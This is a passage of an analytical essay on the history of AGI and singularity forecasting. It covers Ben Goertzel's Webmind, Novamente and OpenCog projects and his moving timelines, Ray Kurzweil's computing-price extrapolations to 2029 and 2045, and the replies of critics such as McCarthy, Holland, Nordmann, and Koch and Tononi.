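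Goertzel hired wherever he found talent. Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, offered to work for a month without pay and ended up running an office of 60. About 45 of the company's staff worked on the "AI Engine", a program intended to think. The others sold simpler products. The Market Predictor used news to forecast share prices, but Goertzel found hardly anyone would buy such a system, because the market was full of frauds and clever people fooling themselves. A program for categorizing documents sold a little better, mainly to internet firms, but in 2000 those firms began to run out of money too.

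That summer an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation. According to Webmind's bankruptcy notice, the wire transfer was being arranged at the time. Siciliano's friends put together another round, but a large part of it fell through when a minor scandal about one investor made the news. Most of the Brazilian programmers had no idea how bad things were until they learned from a short email from New York that it was their last day.

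Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and his own failure to turn the research into products quickly enough. He denied that the AI's slow progress had been decisive, and wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as companies designing new chips sometimes do.

### Many specialists and one store of knowledge

Goertzel bet that no single algorithm would produce general intelligence and that copying the brain was unnecessary. In his academic books he had described the mind as a population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another and create new programs from what they find. He called this the psynet model. He had tried for years to turn it into rigorous mathematics and admitted that he had failed. His first attempt to program it, in 1994, did little before the computer ran out of memory.

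In *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel described the Webmind version's memory as a large network of linked nodes. Software agents moved along the links and added nodes and links wherever they detected a pattern. By the late summer of 1998 the team had concluded that a few general kinds of agent were not enough, so they divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, categorisation, numerical data, learning by simulated evolution, and "psyche", which covered feelings and motivations. All the modules read from the same network and wrote their results to it.

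The modules were supposed to make up for one another's weaknesses. In a network of a million nodes, a reasoning module that tried to combine every node with every other would have to examine about half a trillion pairs, which is far too many. If a process that needs less computation first marks the twenty nodes most closely associated with each one, at most twenty million pairs remain, or one in 25,000. The evolutionary module can then combine nodes that often turn up together into a new concept, and the reasoning module can test whether the concept is useful. Goertzel later called this "cognitive synergy".

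His argument against mainstream AI followed from this design. Most researchers worked on one ability at a time and assumed that the results could eventually be combined. Goertzel thought that the best way to build an ability by itself was often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. If so, the specialists' programs would not fit together no matter how good each became.

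But modules that help one another also interfere with one another. The engine had hundreds of interacting settings, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. If a hundred settings with two values each were independent, an engineer could find the best combination in at most 200 trials. If every setting affects all the others, the best could be any of more than 10³⁰ combinations. Nobody would try them all, but Webmind could hardly run experiments, because the system was hundreds of times too slow even to begin teaching it.

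Goertzel's essay on the collapse also reported no test in which the modules together did better than the best of them alone. The company's products seemed to show the reverse, since both the Market Predictor and the document sorter worked with simpler methods and a few parts borrowed from the engine. He claimed 98 per cent accuracy for the document sorter, against 40 to 60 per cent for its competitors, but that figure is not evidence for the complete engine. Simple programs often do better at narrow tasks, so the products did not refute synergy either, but left it untested.

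The last part of the bet was that the program would examine itself. The first version would report on its own state and adjust its own settings. People would also teach it in a simple simulated world of files and directories, so that it could understand "moving to a new house" by comparison with moving a file. Goertzel said this part did not work yet. Later the program would learn programming and AI theory and rewrite its own code, much like Yudkowsky's seed AI. In 1998 Yudkowsky had allowed between an hour and a year for the final step to the singularity, but Goertzel expected self-modification to take years to produce superhuman intelligence.

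### The deadlines of 2001

In March 2001, weeks before his company closed, Goertzel estimated that his team would complete a program capable of highly intelligent conversation in English within one to three years, and that it would be able to improve its own source code one to three years after that. He called these "very gutsy claims" and acknowledged that people had made similar ones throughout the history of AI without fulfilling them. He thought his were different because hardware and cognitive science had advanced, and because he knew how to build such a program.

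In April, weeks after the company failed, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Webmind* that the remaining team could finish the first version in 9 to 24 months if it found funding. His longest estimate had previously been three years. He may have learned something encouraging, since one of the Brazilians had just rewritten the core of the program, previously part of 750,000 lines of code, in about 5,000 lines. But he was now also asking for money, which is easier to raise with a shorter estimate.

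It was also unclear what Goertzel was promising. According to the bankruptcy notice, the finished engine would show "true human-level intelligence", and the company had scheduled it for mid-2002. In his April article, he expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better in some domains. A version that could compete with people might follow within a couple of years, and a dramatically smarter one a few years later. That would put human-level AI at about 2004 or 2005, two or three years later than the notice implied.

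Goertzel described the engine as three-quarters finished. He compared his engineers to a team that had built the world's first rocket but ran out of money with only the nose cone left to add. Most of the code at Webmind did exist, but nobody had been able to teach the program anything, so the hardest question, whether a mind would develop in it, was still open.

### Novamente and OpenCog

A few dozen programmers, most of them Brazilian, kept working without pay after the bankruptcy. Goertzel soon looked for new backers among singularity enthusiasts. In June 2001, he told Yudkowsky's SL4 list that he wanted investors for a firm that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins (Goertzel 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience*).

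Novamente, the new AI system, began as a spare-time project that same year. The name can be read as "new mind" and also means "again" in Portuguese. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that the programmers had built perhaps 40 per cent of the system and that three people were working on it full time. Consulting paid for the work. Customers, including the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command, bought pattern-finding and language analysis, but none wanted to pay for a machine that could understand itself.

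Novamente kept Webmind's approach of having a human teach an AI pupil, but the two now met as figures in a simulated three-dimensional world. The pupil learned to play fetch, and the programmers tested whether it remembered that an object still existed after the teacher hid it, which human babies learn in their first year or so. The first 40 per cent of the programming had taken six years. At that pace the rest would have taken another nine, until about 2016, but Goertzel hoped to go much faster with full-time staff.

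In 2008 he and his colleagues used part of this software as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project. Its later version, OpenCog Hyperon, still follows the plan of the late 1990s. Chace writes in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel wants neural networks, logical reasoning and simulated evolution to contribute to one large "knowledge graph", a map of how objects, events and ideas are related. Chace adds that few others have tried this, probably because the mathematics is complicated and the system is hard to scale up.

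### If we really, really try

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk by video, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", to TransVision, a transhumanist conference in Helsinki. He used "positive singularity" to mean one that turns out well for people. He claimed that about ten years would be enough if society supplied the money and the will, but he did not expect it to.

He supported the claim with two stories. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual and handed in his solutions some days later. The problems turned out to be famous unsolved ones. Goertzel suggested that people may fail to build thinking machines because everyone has told them it will take generations. The other story was the Manhattan Project, in which the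 United States built an atomic bomb in about three years once it decided it had to.

The Dantzig story shows that a reputation for difficulty can put people off a problem they could solve, but it cannot show that AI is such a problem. The two theorems were provable with methods Dantzig knew, and people don't retell the cases where a student mistook an impossible problem for homework and failed. Many people in AI had been just as confident as Dantzig. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s thought they would succeed within a generation, and Goertzel himself had spent more than three years at Webmind with a team who believed, wrongly, that real intelligence was close.

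The Manhattan Project is better evidence, since it shows that urgency and money can greatly shorten a project. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the project began and could calculate roughly how a bomb would work. Most of the money went on producing enough enriched uranium and plutonium. AI researchers in 2006 had no comparable discovery and did not agree on what a mind requires. Adding engineers cannot speed up work on a design that nobody knows to be right.

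Yudkowsky had used the same comparison for his own five-year claim in 1998. In both cases the speaker already had a design in mind, and the comparison is much more persuasive to people who accept that design.

Goertzel was more cautious in the 2007 talk. He said it was easier to predict what would happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not tell how long the next version of Windows would take. He thought copying the brain would probably take until about 2040, because scientists knew too little about its higher functions. A computer science approach might be much quicker but was riskier: "Maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail." He said this approach could quite possibly succeed by 2020 with a concerted effort, and joked that the number had "a nice ring to it". He said Novamente might do it in five years with enough money and if everything went right.

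### Could he be shown wrong?

Chace reports that, nearly twenty years after the TransVision talk, Goertzel believed the singularity had been possible within a decade but had not happened because humanity had not really tried. He pointed to the trillions that the American government had found for the economy after the 2008 financial crisis. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) likewise reported that he saw money and computing infrastructure as the main obstacles.

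This answer is consistent with what he said in 2006. A conditional claim remains untested until somebody meets its condition, and Goertzel never said how much money or how many staff would count as really trying. He can therefore always reply that too little was spent. The five-year claim for Novamente is even harder to disprove, because "everything went right" nearly means that the project succeeded.

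Goertzel also had explanations for why well-funded projects had failed. Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of common sense, had been funded every year since 1984. Goertzel said in 2001 that it had little to show for the money because it concentrated on encoding knowledge. He said the Fifth Generation project, Japan's large government-funded attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, lacked a theory of mind. These explanations may be good, but they change the condition from "if we really try" to "if we really try with the right theory", and Goertzel thought hardly anyone else had a serious theory.

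A failed project can count against the claim without refuting it. Suppose an observer in 1998 gave Goertzel's design a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it was sound, she thought Webmind, with its three years and roughly 45 people, had a 30 per cent chance of producing something that clearly thinks. If it was not, she thought Webmind had no chance. When Webmind failed, her confidence in the design should have fallen to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 per cent. Two more failures of the same weight would lower it to about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the slow progress of Novamente and OpenCog should count for less than Webmind's failure because they had much less money. Still, the longer a design goes without results, the less one should believe in it, even if its author never has enough money.

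Goertzel could have made the claim testable by naming a budget and saying what the program should be able to do after each year of work. Webmind's 2001 plans came fairly close to doing so, and the company's successors did not meet them.

Other people eventually spent very large sums on AI. According to Chace, Goertzel disagreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw him as rushing towards superintelligence with almost nothing but neural networks. If such networks lead to human-level AI, Goertzel will have been right that money and determination could bring it quickly, but wrong about the method. If they do not, he can say that the money went to the wrong design, but his own proposal will remain untested.

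### The date moves

| When he said it | Date implied | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Conversing program 2002 to 2004, self-improving version 2003 to 2007 | None stated |
| April 2001 | First version early 2002 to spring 2003 | Funding for the remaining team |
| 2006 | 2016 | "If we really, really try" |
| Early 2007 | 2020 | A concerted, funded effort |
| Early 2007 | About 2012 | Novamente gets enough money and everything goes right |
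| 2009 | 2016 | Caveat from 2006 |
| 2010 | 2020 | Serious effort |
| 2024 | 2027 to 2032 | None reported |

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of Goertzel's talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity". In 2009 he told the Summit that he had seven years left. In a 2010 article, the estimate was ten years again.

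The return to ten years fits Goertzel's original claim better than the countdown did, though it looks like an evasion. If the work needs ten years of serious effort and the effort has not started, the wait is still ten years. The countdown assumed the ten years had begun, even as Goertzel complained that they had not. But his own group had been working throughout. If success was as far off in 2010 as it had been in 2006, then by his own estimate four years of work on Novamente and OpenCog had brought it no closer.

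In 2024, Goertzel predicted that human-level AI, followed by superintelligence, would arrive within three to eight years, probably by 2030. Unlike his earlier forecasts, this one was not conditional on funding, so readers can check it without deciding whether anyone really tried.

### What audiences made of him

By 2009 Goertzel had a large and mostly friendly audience. Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people at that year's Summit in New York, including two London hedge fund managers who thought the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. But most of the audience did not share his timetable. According to live coverage in The New Atlantis (2009), another speaker, Itamar Arel, asked who expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. About a fifth raised their hands, and Arel was surprised that so few did.

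The New Atlantis's writer found Goertzel lively but out of date. Goertzel spent a long time on the ambiguity of ordinary language, using figures in the virtual world Second Life. The writer called this a beginner's problem that AI had failed to solve since the start. Goertzel also cited AI programs that had found useful results in scientific data, and the writer replied that the field had turned to such practical work decades earlier because its grander aims had failed. Goertzel closed by saying that the singularity needed money and C++ programmers. The criticism was fair to the talk, which supported a very large claim with small demonstrations, but it did not consider whether combining the modules could work.

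Forbes quoted a sceptic from outside the event, Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. He said that human-comparable AI was "really hard", that researchers were nowhere near it, and that none of his colleagues ever mentioned the singularity. His remark shows how little the subject came up in an ordinary university department, though one student cannot speak for the profession.

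Sharper criticism came from people who knew the movement well. In October 2007 a reader called "Utilitarian" left a long comment on the blog post *The Superlative Summary*, listing the blogger's opinions. One was that Goertzel and Peter Voss made extreme claims about how soon world-changing technologies would be practical, and had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". Utilitarian thought this seemed correct, but added that people generally set their margins of error too narrow and that forecasts should allow for a very wide range of outcomes.

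Goertzel rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated he was. The charge was still fair in 2007 for his March 2001 forecasts, whose first deadline had passed more than three years earlier, but it was too early to apply it to the ten-year talk. The anonymous commenter's agreement is weak evidence, although the commenter took the dangers of advanced AI seriously and had no obvious reason to mock people who predicted it.

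A less patient blogger, in the 2008 post *webmind is terrible thing to waste*, quoted an early promise of a public prototype by mid-1997 and asked whether Goertzel was a modern Prometheus, years ahead of the necessary computing power, or a warning to others.

In March 2024 the neurologist Steven Novella, who writes on science and scepticism, discussed the new forecast in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* Goertzel had based it on Kurzweil's rule that technology advances exponentially, the rapid progress of large language models, and his own work on OpenCog Hyperon. Novella answered that exponential growth often stops, and that airliners had not become faster in fifty years. He added that Goertzel himself did not think language models would lead to general intelligence, so their progress was weak evidence of when it would arrive. He found the OpenCog argument the most interesting, because brains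 also seem to combine many specialised systems, but nobody knew whether linked programs would become a mind or just keep running side by side.

The last objection is the best of the three, and it applied equally to Webmind in 2001. Novella was less convincing when he called it "pretty damning" that Goertzel admitted he might be wrong and that a quantum computer might prove necessary. It is good for a forecaster to admit he might be wrong, but that admission should have led Goertzel to give a wider range than three to eight years. Novella, who described himself as a non-expert, suspected that 20 to 30 years was more accurate, but he offered no calculation for that either.

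### Voss and the AGI conferences

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and self-taught AI theorist, founded and led another small private laboratory, Adaptive A.I., which he set up in 2001 to build general intelligence. In an interview quoted under the 2007 blog post, he said that the novelist Ayn Rand's theory of knowledge had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence, although her view of free will contradicted the possibility of human-level AI. The commenter who called him miscalibrated gave no example of a dated prediction, so the charge is harder to assess in his case than in Goertzel's. Voss's best-known estimate, quoted by Goertzel, was that 80 per cent of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence, that 80 per cent of the rest thought it impossible or very distant, that 80 per cent of those left worked on something narrower, and that 80 per cent of the remainder had the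 wrong theory. That leaves 16 people in every 10,000. The estimate was plainly rhetorical, but both men could use it to discount the opinion of nearly everyone in the field.

Goertzel wanted to be part of that field. He and Pei Wang, the logician who had been Webmind's first paid employee, edited a book of technical papers on general intelligence, held a workshop in 2006 and helped to start an annual conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Wang recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence* that several books proposing to build intelligence as a whole had come from outside mainstream AI around the time some well-known AI researchers were calling for a return to the original goal. The conferences brought the two groups together. They also published proceedings, which gave people like Goertzel something closer to the peer-reviewed setting that Sandberg had recommended to Yudkowsky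 in 2002.

The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) gives an idea of the mix of prediction and technical research at the second conference, whose participants also answered one of the early surveys on when human-level AI would arrive. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a keynote and put the singularity at 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date. The best-paper prize, named after Kurzweil, went to four researchers at the University of Bamberg for combining two methods of writing programs automatically. Their paper was ordinary technical work that other specialists could check, and it did not depend on any predicted date for the singularity.

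The referees and speakers at such a conference had mostly chosen to work on general intelligence, so acceptance there did not mean that other AI researchers agreed. Goertzel reached the wider profession in 2007, when *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals, published a paper by him. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, the paper was about human-level AI and the possibility of a singularity. Goertzel wrote it in response to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and to a critique of Kurzweil by the AI researcher Drew McDermott.

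## Ray Kurzweil's forecast and how scientists replied

Most scientists who commented on the singularity in the 2000s, including McDermott, were answering Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was an established inventor, not an amateur, who had built a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people and had worked for years on speech recognition. Books such as *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also let him reach the general public in a way that Yudkowsky and Goertzel could not.

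According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He predicted that by 2045 people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines, and he called this merger the singularity. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates. In a $20,000 wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, he also bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029.

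Vinge and Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil expected machines to surpass people soon after matching them, so by that definition his singularity would come shortly after 2029.

### From a price curve to two dates

Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The microchip was the fifth technology on the curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Whenever one technology approached its limits, another had taken over. He expected chips to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

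He explained the curve with a small model in which computing power per dollar depends on how much people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power they have. Those two assumptions produce exponential growth. If people also spend exponentially more on computing, the growth rate itself rises, producing a "double exponential" curve.

Even a double exponential has a finite value at every date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil considered equations in which knowledge grows faster still, for example at a rate proportional to its own square. These reach infinity at a definite date, like the hyperbola in Yudkowsky's letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Kurzweil rejected them because matter and energy are finite and because the historical data fitted the double exponential.

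To turn the curve into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he lowered the figure to 10¹⁶, which he still thought was generous. Hans Moravec, for instance, had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image-processing tissue. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that tissue, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

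Kurzweil's formula implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023. He thought specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could bring this forward to about 2020.

Kurzweil acknowledged that the hardware would not think without the right software, which he proposed to copy from the brain. Researchers could already cut a frozen brain into very thin layers and scan them. He predicted that by 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside. Researchers would turn the scans into mathematical models, region by region, as they had done for several dozen regions. He expected the hardware in 2020 and the software about a decade later, in 2029.

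The weakest part of Kurzweil's forecast is the decade he chose. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his argument step by step. Kurzweil had pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, but twice as much data about a brain does not necessarily mean twice as much understanding of it. He also never compared this growth with the progress of hardware or measured the remaining work in years, so he had no basis for saying that the software would be ready in time.

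The second date comes from a separate calculation. Kurzweil wrote that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. This is also his estimate for all human brains together, assuming ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He did not think matching humanity was a profound enough change to call the singularity. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would bring a year's production to 10³⁵, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

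Kurzweil's date depends heavily on his choice of a billionfold threshold, and AI Impacts could not see why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. With the formula in his appendix and steady spending of a trillion dollars a year, new computers would match all human brains combined in 2026 and exceed them a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold in 2049. The book is also inconsistent, because the appendix gives 2049 for the price of computing that the main text expects in the mid-2040s. For 2045, the formula gives about a fortieth of the computing power he needed.

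Kurzweil was right that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If he had underestimated it a thousandfold, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The growth rate of computing per dollar matters much more. He put a 2005 personal computer at a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. If computing per dollar had kept doubling every year, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2028 and of all humanity in about 2061. If it doubled every two years, the dates would be about 2051 and 2118. His 2045 date for the singularity therefore depends on the doublings speeding up for another forty years.

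### What the amateurs objected to

In June 2002 Goertzel told the SL4 list that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity and probably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He had talked to Kurzweil several times and wrote that Kurzweil reacted to the idea of influencing the singularity with "blank incomprehension".

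Yudkowsky reported two remarks by Kurzweil that he found bizarre. In an online discussion with Vinge, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but said that the singularity "would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040". At a nanotechnology meeting, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil answered that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was using "singularity" to mean "the ordinary progress of technology". In Kurzweil's forecast, industry would produce superintelligent machines as it had produced earlier products, and then continue at the same pace.

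Kurzweil's own formula supports the complaint. Under it, computing per dollar doubles about every ten months in 2029, when he expected machines to reach human level, and about every eight months in 2045. A vast new population of machine researchers would therefore shorten the doubling time by only about two months. Yet in the 2001 essay Kurzweil also imagined scientists who were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and who would make a century of progress in an hour (a million hours is about 114 years). These forecasts conflict, because designers who did a century of work every hour would not need eight months to double the power of computers.

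Kurzweil could have answered that his model already includes feedback from better computers, and that the curve stayed smooth for a century while engineers' tools improved enormously. Hanson used similar evidence against Vinge in 1998. But until now people have done the thinking and computers have only helped them, so the smoothness of the past curve does not show what happens when computers take over the thinking.

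Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil left nothing for anyone to do. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil took any suggestion that people could improve the chances of a good singularity as an admission that it might go wrong without them, and argued against it. Yudkowsky guessed that he did this because inevitability is easier to defend on television. Whatever his reasons, Kurzweil did talk as if nothing could stop the process. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he compared ethical debates about technology to "stones in a stream", which the water runs around.

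Yudkowsky had a stake in this criticism. He had founded the Singularity Institute to bring about the singularity, and it needed donors and recruits, who had less reason to join if the singularity was coming anyway. He still thought Kurzweil's work was probably useful on balance, because people who liked its sanitised version of the idea might look up "singularity" and find the institute. He refused to help spread that version, though, because he thought it was attractive but untrue.

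### Hardware without a theory

In April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. He did not invite anyone who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so the panel argued over how soon intelligent machines would come. Kurzweil and Moravec expected them within decades. Their main opponents were John Holland and John Koza, who had spent their careers on programs that improve by a kind of simulated evolution.

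Holland thought people understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades. Everyone agreed that fusion would be valuable, but in his view the theory was not good enough. Kurzweil had said that something like Moore's law applied to software too. When Holland asked for evidence, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

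Kurzweil's answer to the lack of a theory was to copy the brain, since an engineer who copies a working machine closely enough need not understand why it works. But the engineer must know which details matter, and Holland complained that nobody did. His objection applied at least as strongly to the amateurs. Murray, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all relied on their own theories of mind, and none had a working program to show that his theory was right. Someone who thought that enough computing power and data could make up for a missing theory, as McKinstry came close to arguing, would not be troubled by the objection.

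Koza's objection was about how much computation learning takes. As one listener understood him, he had repeatedly tried to evolve programs that could do something like one second's worth of a brain's activity, and each attempt took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on ordinary computers. Kurzweil replied that a program has to learn a skill only once, because anyone can copy the result, just as buyers of speech recognition software get a program that has already been trained.

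Kurzweil could have added that, by his own figures, the learning would take a modest amount of computation. If each second of a thirty-year life, about a billion seconds, took 10¹⁵ operations to learn, the total would be 10²⁴ operations. A machine running at his 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second would finish in about nineteen months. But this holds only if seconds of thought can be learned separately and then combined, and Koza's experiments were far too small to test that.

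Someone in the audience asked whether the intelligent programs of a century later could run on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to think those computers lacked the memory and speed. The audience member accepted the point about memory but wondered why a program on slow hardware could not think slowly. If it could, slow hardware would not explain why nobody had even a slow thinking program. A better answer would have been that researchers need fast computers to find the right program, because they cannot run thousands of experiments if each takes a year.

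### John McCarthy and the pace of progress

Two people replied to Kurzweil's Edge talk on 25 March 2002. In Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), *The Singularity*, John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he objected to the date. He argued that it required fundamental new ideas, which nobody could schedule, and wrote, "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years". He was also disappointed that Kurzweil made "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems.

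The remark about cheerleading was somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, who had spent years on speech recognition, and it did not apply to the amateurs, who were all trying to build something. McCarthy's objection to dates applied to nearly everyone. The date ranges Yudkowsky gave in 2001 and 2002 both fall within McCarthy's 5 to 500 years, but they imply far more knowledge than McCarthy thought anyone had. Still, a person who cannot name a year can give probabilities, as Leitl had done on the Extropians list. McCarthy himself hinted at one when he doubted that it would take as long as 500 years.

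McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. Crossing North America overland took an expedition in 1804, but by 1869 there was a railway. Armies fought the battle of New Orleans in 1815 because nobody there knew the war was over, but by 1870 a telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. The nineteenth century also brought anaesthetics, the germ theory of disease and electric light. He thought people could go a month without twentieth-century inventions far more easily than without nineteenth-century ones.

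Kurzweil and McCarthy were measuring different things, and both could be right. The price of a calculation had fallen faster and faster, while the effect of inventions on daily life may have peaked earlier. But Kurzweil claimed that his law covered all technology. He wrote that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He had no unit for this general progress, and his total is too high even if the rate does double every decade. It counts each decade as if all of it proceeded at the rate reached at its end. With smooth doubling, the total is under 15,000 years.

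In the same talk he extended the law to medicine. He said life expectancy was rising by over a hundred days a year, and within ten years would be rising by more than a year every year. By the early 2010s it had risen that fast in a few countries recovering from war or AIDS, such as Rwanda and Zimbabwe, but they were catching up with the rest of the world. In the longest-lived countries it was still rising by a few months a year at most. McCarthy's objection therefore weakens the general law, but not the claim about the price of computing. It also does not apply to the amateurs' forecasts, because neither Goertzel's design nor Yudkowsky's seed AI required medicine or transport to improve at any particular rate.

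The other reply came from Forrest Sawyer, a journalist. He thought Kurzweil's talk of human "destiny" was "closer to religious dogma" than to a statement about evolution, since evolution has no goal and bacteria do at least as well in it as people. He thought the future would depend on human decisions, or on failures to decide. Sawyer was far more pessimistic about technology than Yudkowsky, but he had made the same criticism three months earlier, that Kurzweil's future seemed to happen without anyone choosing it.

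### Curves that level off and wishful thinking

In June 2008 the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report, *The Singularity*. Its introduction mentioned the nickname "rapture of the geeks", but the magazine gave space to both sides, including Vinge and Hanson. Only three of the prominent scientists and technologists it interviewed expected a singularity within seventy years. Gordon Moore, whose law makes up the latest part of Kurzweil's curve, was not one of the three.

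The sharpest attack came from Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of cars, aeroplanes, telephones, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. He was born in 1956 and had mainly seen computers improve. One reader replied with a list of several dozen inventions from Nordmann's lifetime, from pacemakers to mobile phones. Neither list settles much, because the result depends on which inventions a person counts and how much weight each gets.

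Nordmann's objection to extrapolation is stronger. He pointed out that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Observers cannot assume a similar trend in biology or psychology, where no industry is working to the same timetable. Even the chip industry expected to hit physical limits.

Nordmann's example was the direct connection of brains to computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the connection would be as fast as speech. Strict exponential growth of twenty times every four years would actually make it far faster than speech, at about 1.4 million bits a minute, or some 36,000 words. Nordmann said that the real limit was the great concentration a person needs to send each bit, and that removing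 it would take much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The growth in bits per minute does not measure progress toward that knowledge.

This difficulty is usually called the S-curve. A new technology improves slowly, then very fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and in the middle stretch nobody can tell the curve from an exponential by looking at it. Kurzweil had answered this objection in 2001. He agreed that every technology, including chips, follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one starts as the old one flattens, so overall progress stays exponential. He could show that this had happened at least four times in computing. Some of Nordmann's readers made the same reply.

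Four successes are real evidence, and better than most forecasters have, but they do not establish a law. The chain of technologies implies that a successor will appear, but it can't be used to predict when, and a ten-year gap between one technology and the next would ruin a forecast that depends on doublings every eight or ten months. Kurzweil's most explicitly testable prediction was that chips would reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits would take over.

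The S-curve objection applied to one of the amateurs' arguments, Yudkowsky's four-year sum from 1996, which needed computers to keep doubling forever. But by 2001 he thought a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough, and Goertzel's estimates depended on programmers and money, so neither view required chips to keep improving. The equivalent objection to their views was Hanson's, that an AI would use up the easiest improvements to itself first.

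Nordmann also accused the believers of wishful thinking, which he thought spread through collaboration. When an engineer, a physiologist and a computer scientist work on a joint project, each has to trust the others' claims and wants to believe that the combination will do wonders. Outrageous claims that a specialist would attack within his own subject therefore go unchallenged. The charge of wishful thinking fits Kurzweil well. In the Edge talk, at 53, he said that his generation was "right on the edge" of living long enough for medicine to keep them alive, and he would be 97 in 2045.

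The best reply to Nordmann's suspicion of wishful thinking is that people who want something to be true are sometimes right, so a critic still has to find the mistake in their argument. One of his readers added that he had hardly mentioned the main question, which was whether anyone could build a program that improved itself, known as a seed AI. Accelerating progress in the past would support the idea of a singularity, the reader argued, but was not necessary for it. This is correct. Nordmann's attack on extrapolation weakens Kurzweil's dates but does not affect the case for seed AI, though his suspicion of wishful thinking does apply to amateurs who hoped to live forever or to avoid paying off a mortgage.

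### The worm with 302 neurons

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, published in the same issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) criticized Kurzweil's plan for the software. They believed that machines could in principle be conscious, and both ran detailed computer simulations of the brain's cortex. But they doubted that modelling the brain would show anyone how to build a conscious machine within the next few decades.

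They cited the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists finished mapping its wiring in 1986, including roughly 6,000 chemical connections, but more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of how its nervous system functions. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a couple of hundred trillion connections. Tracing them one by one was close to impossible, and might not help much, since the strength of each connection keeps changing.

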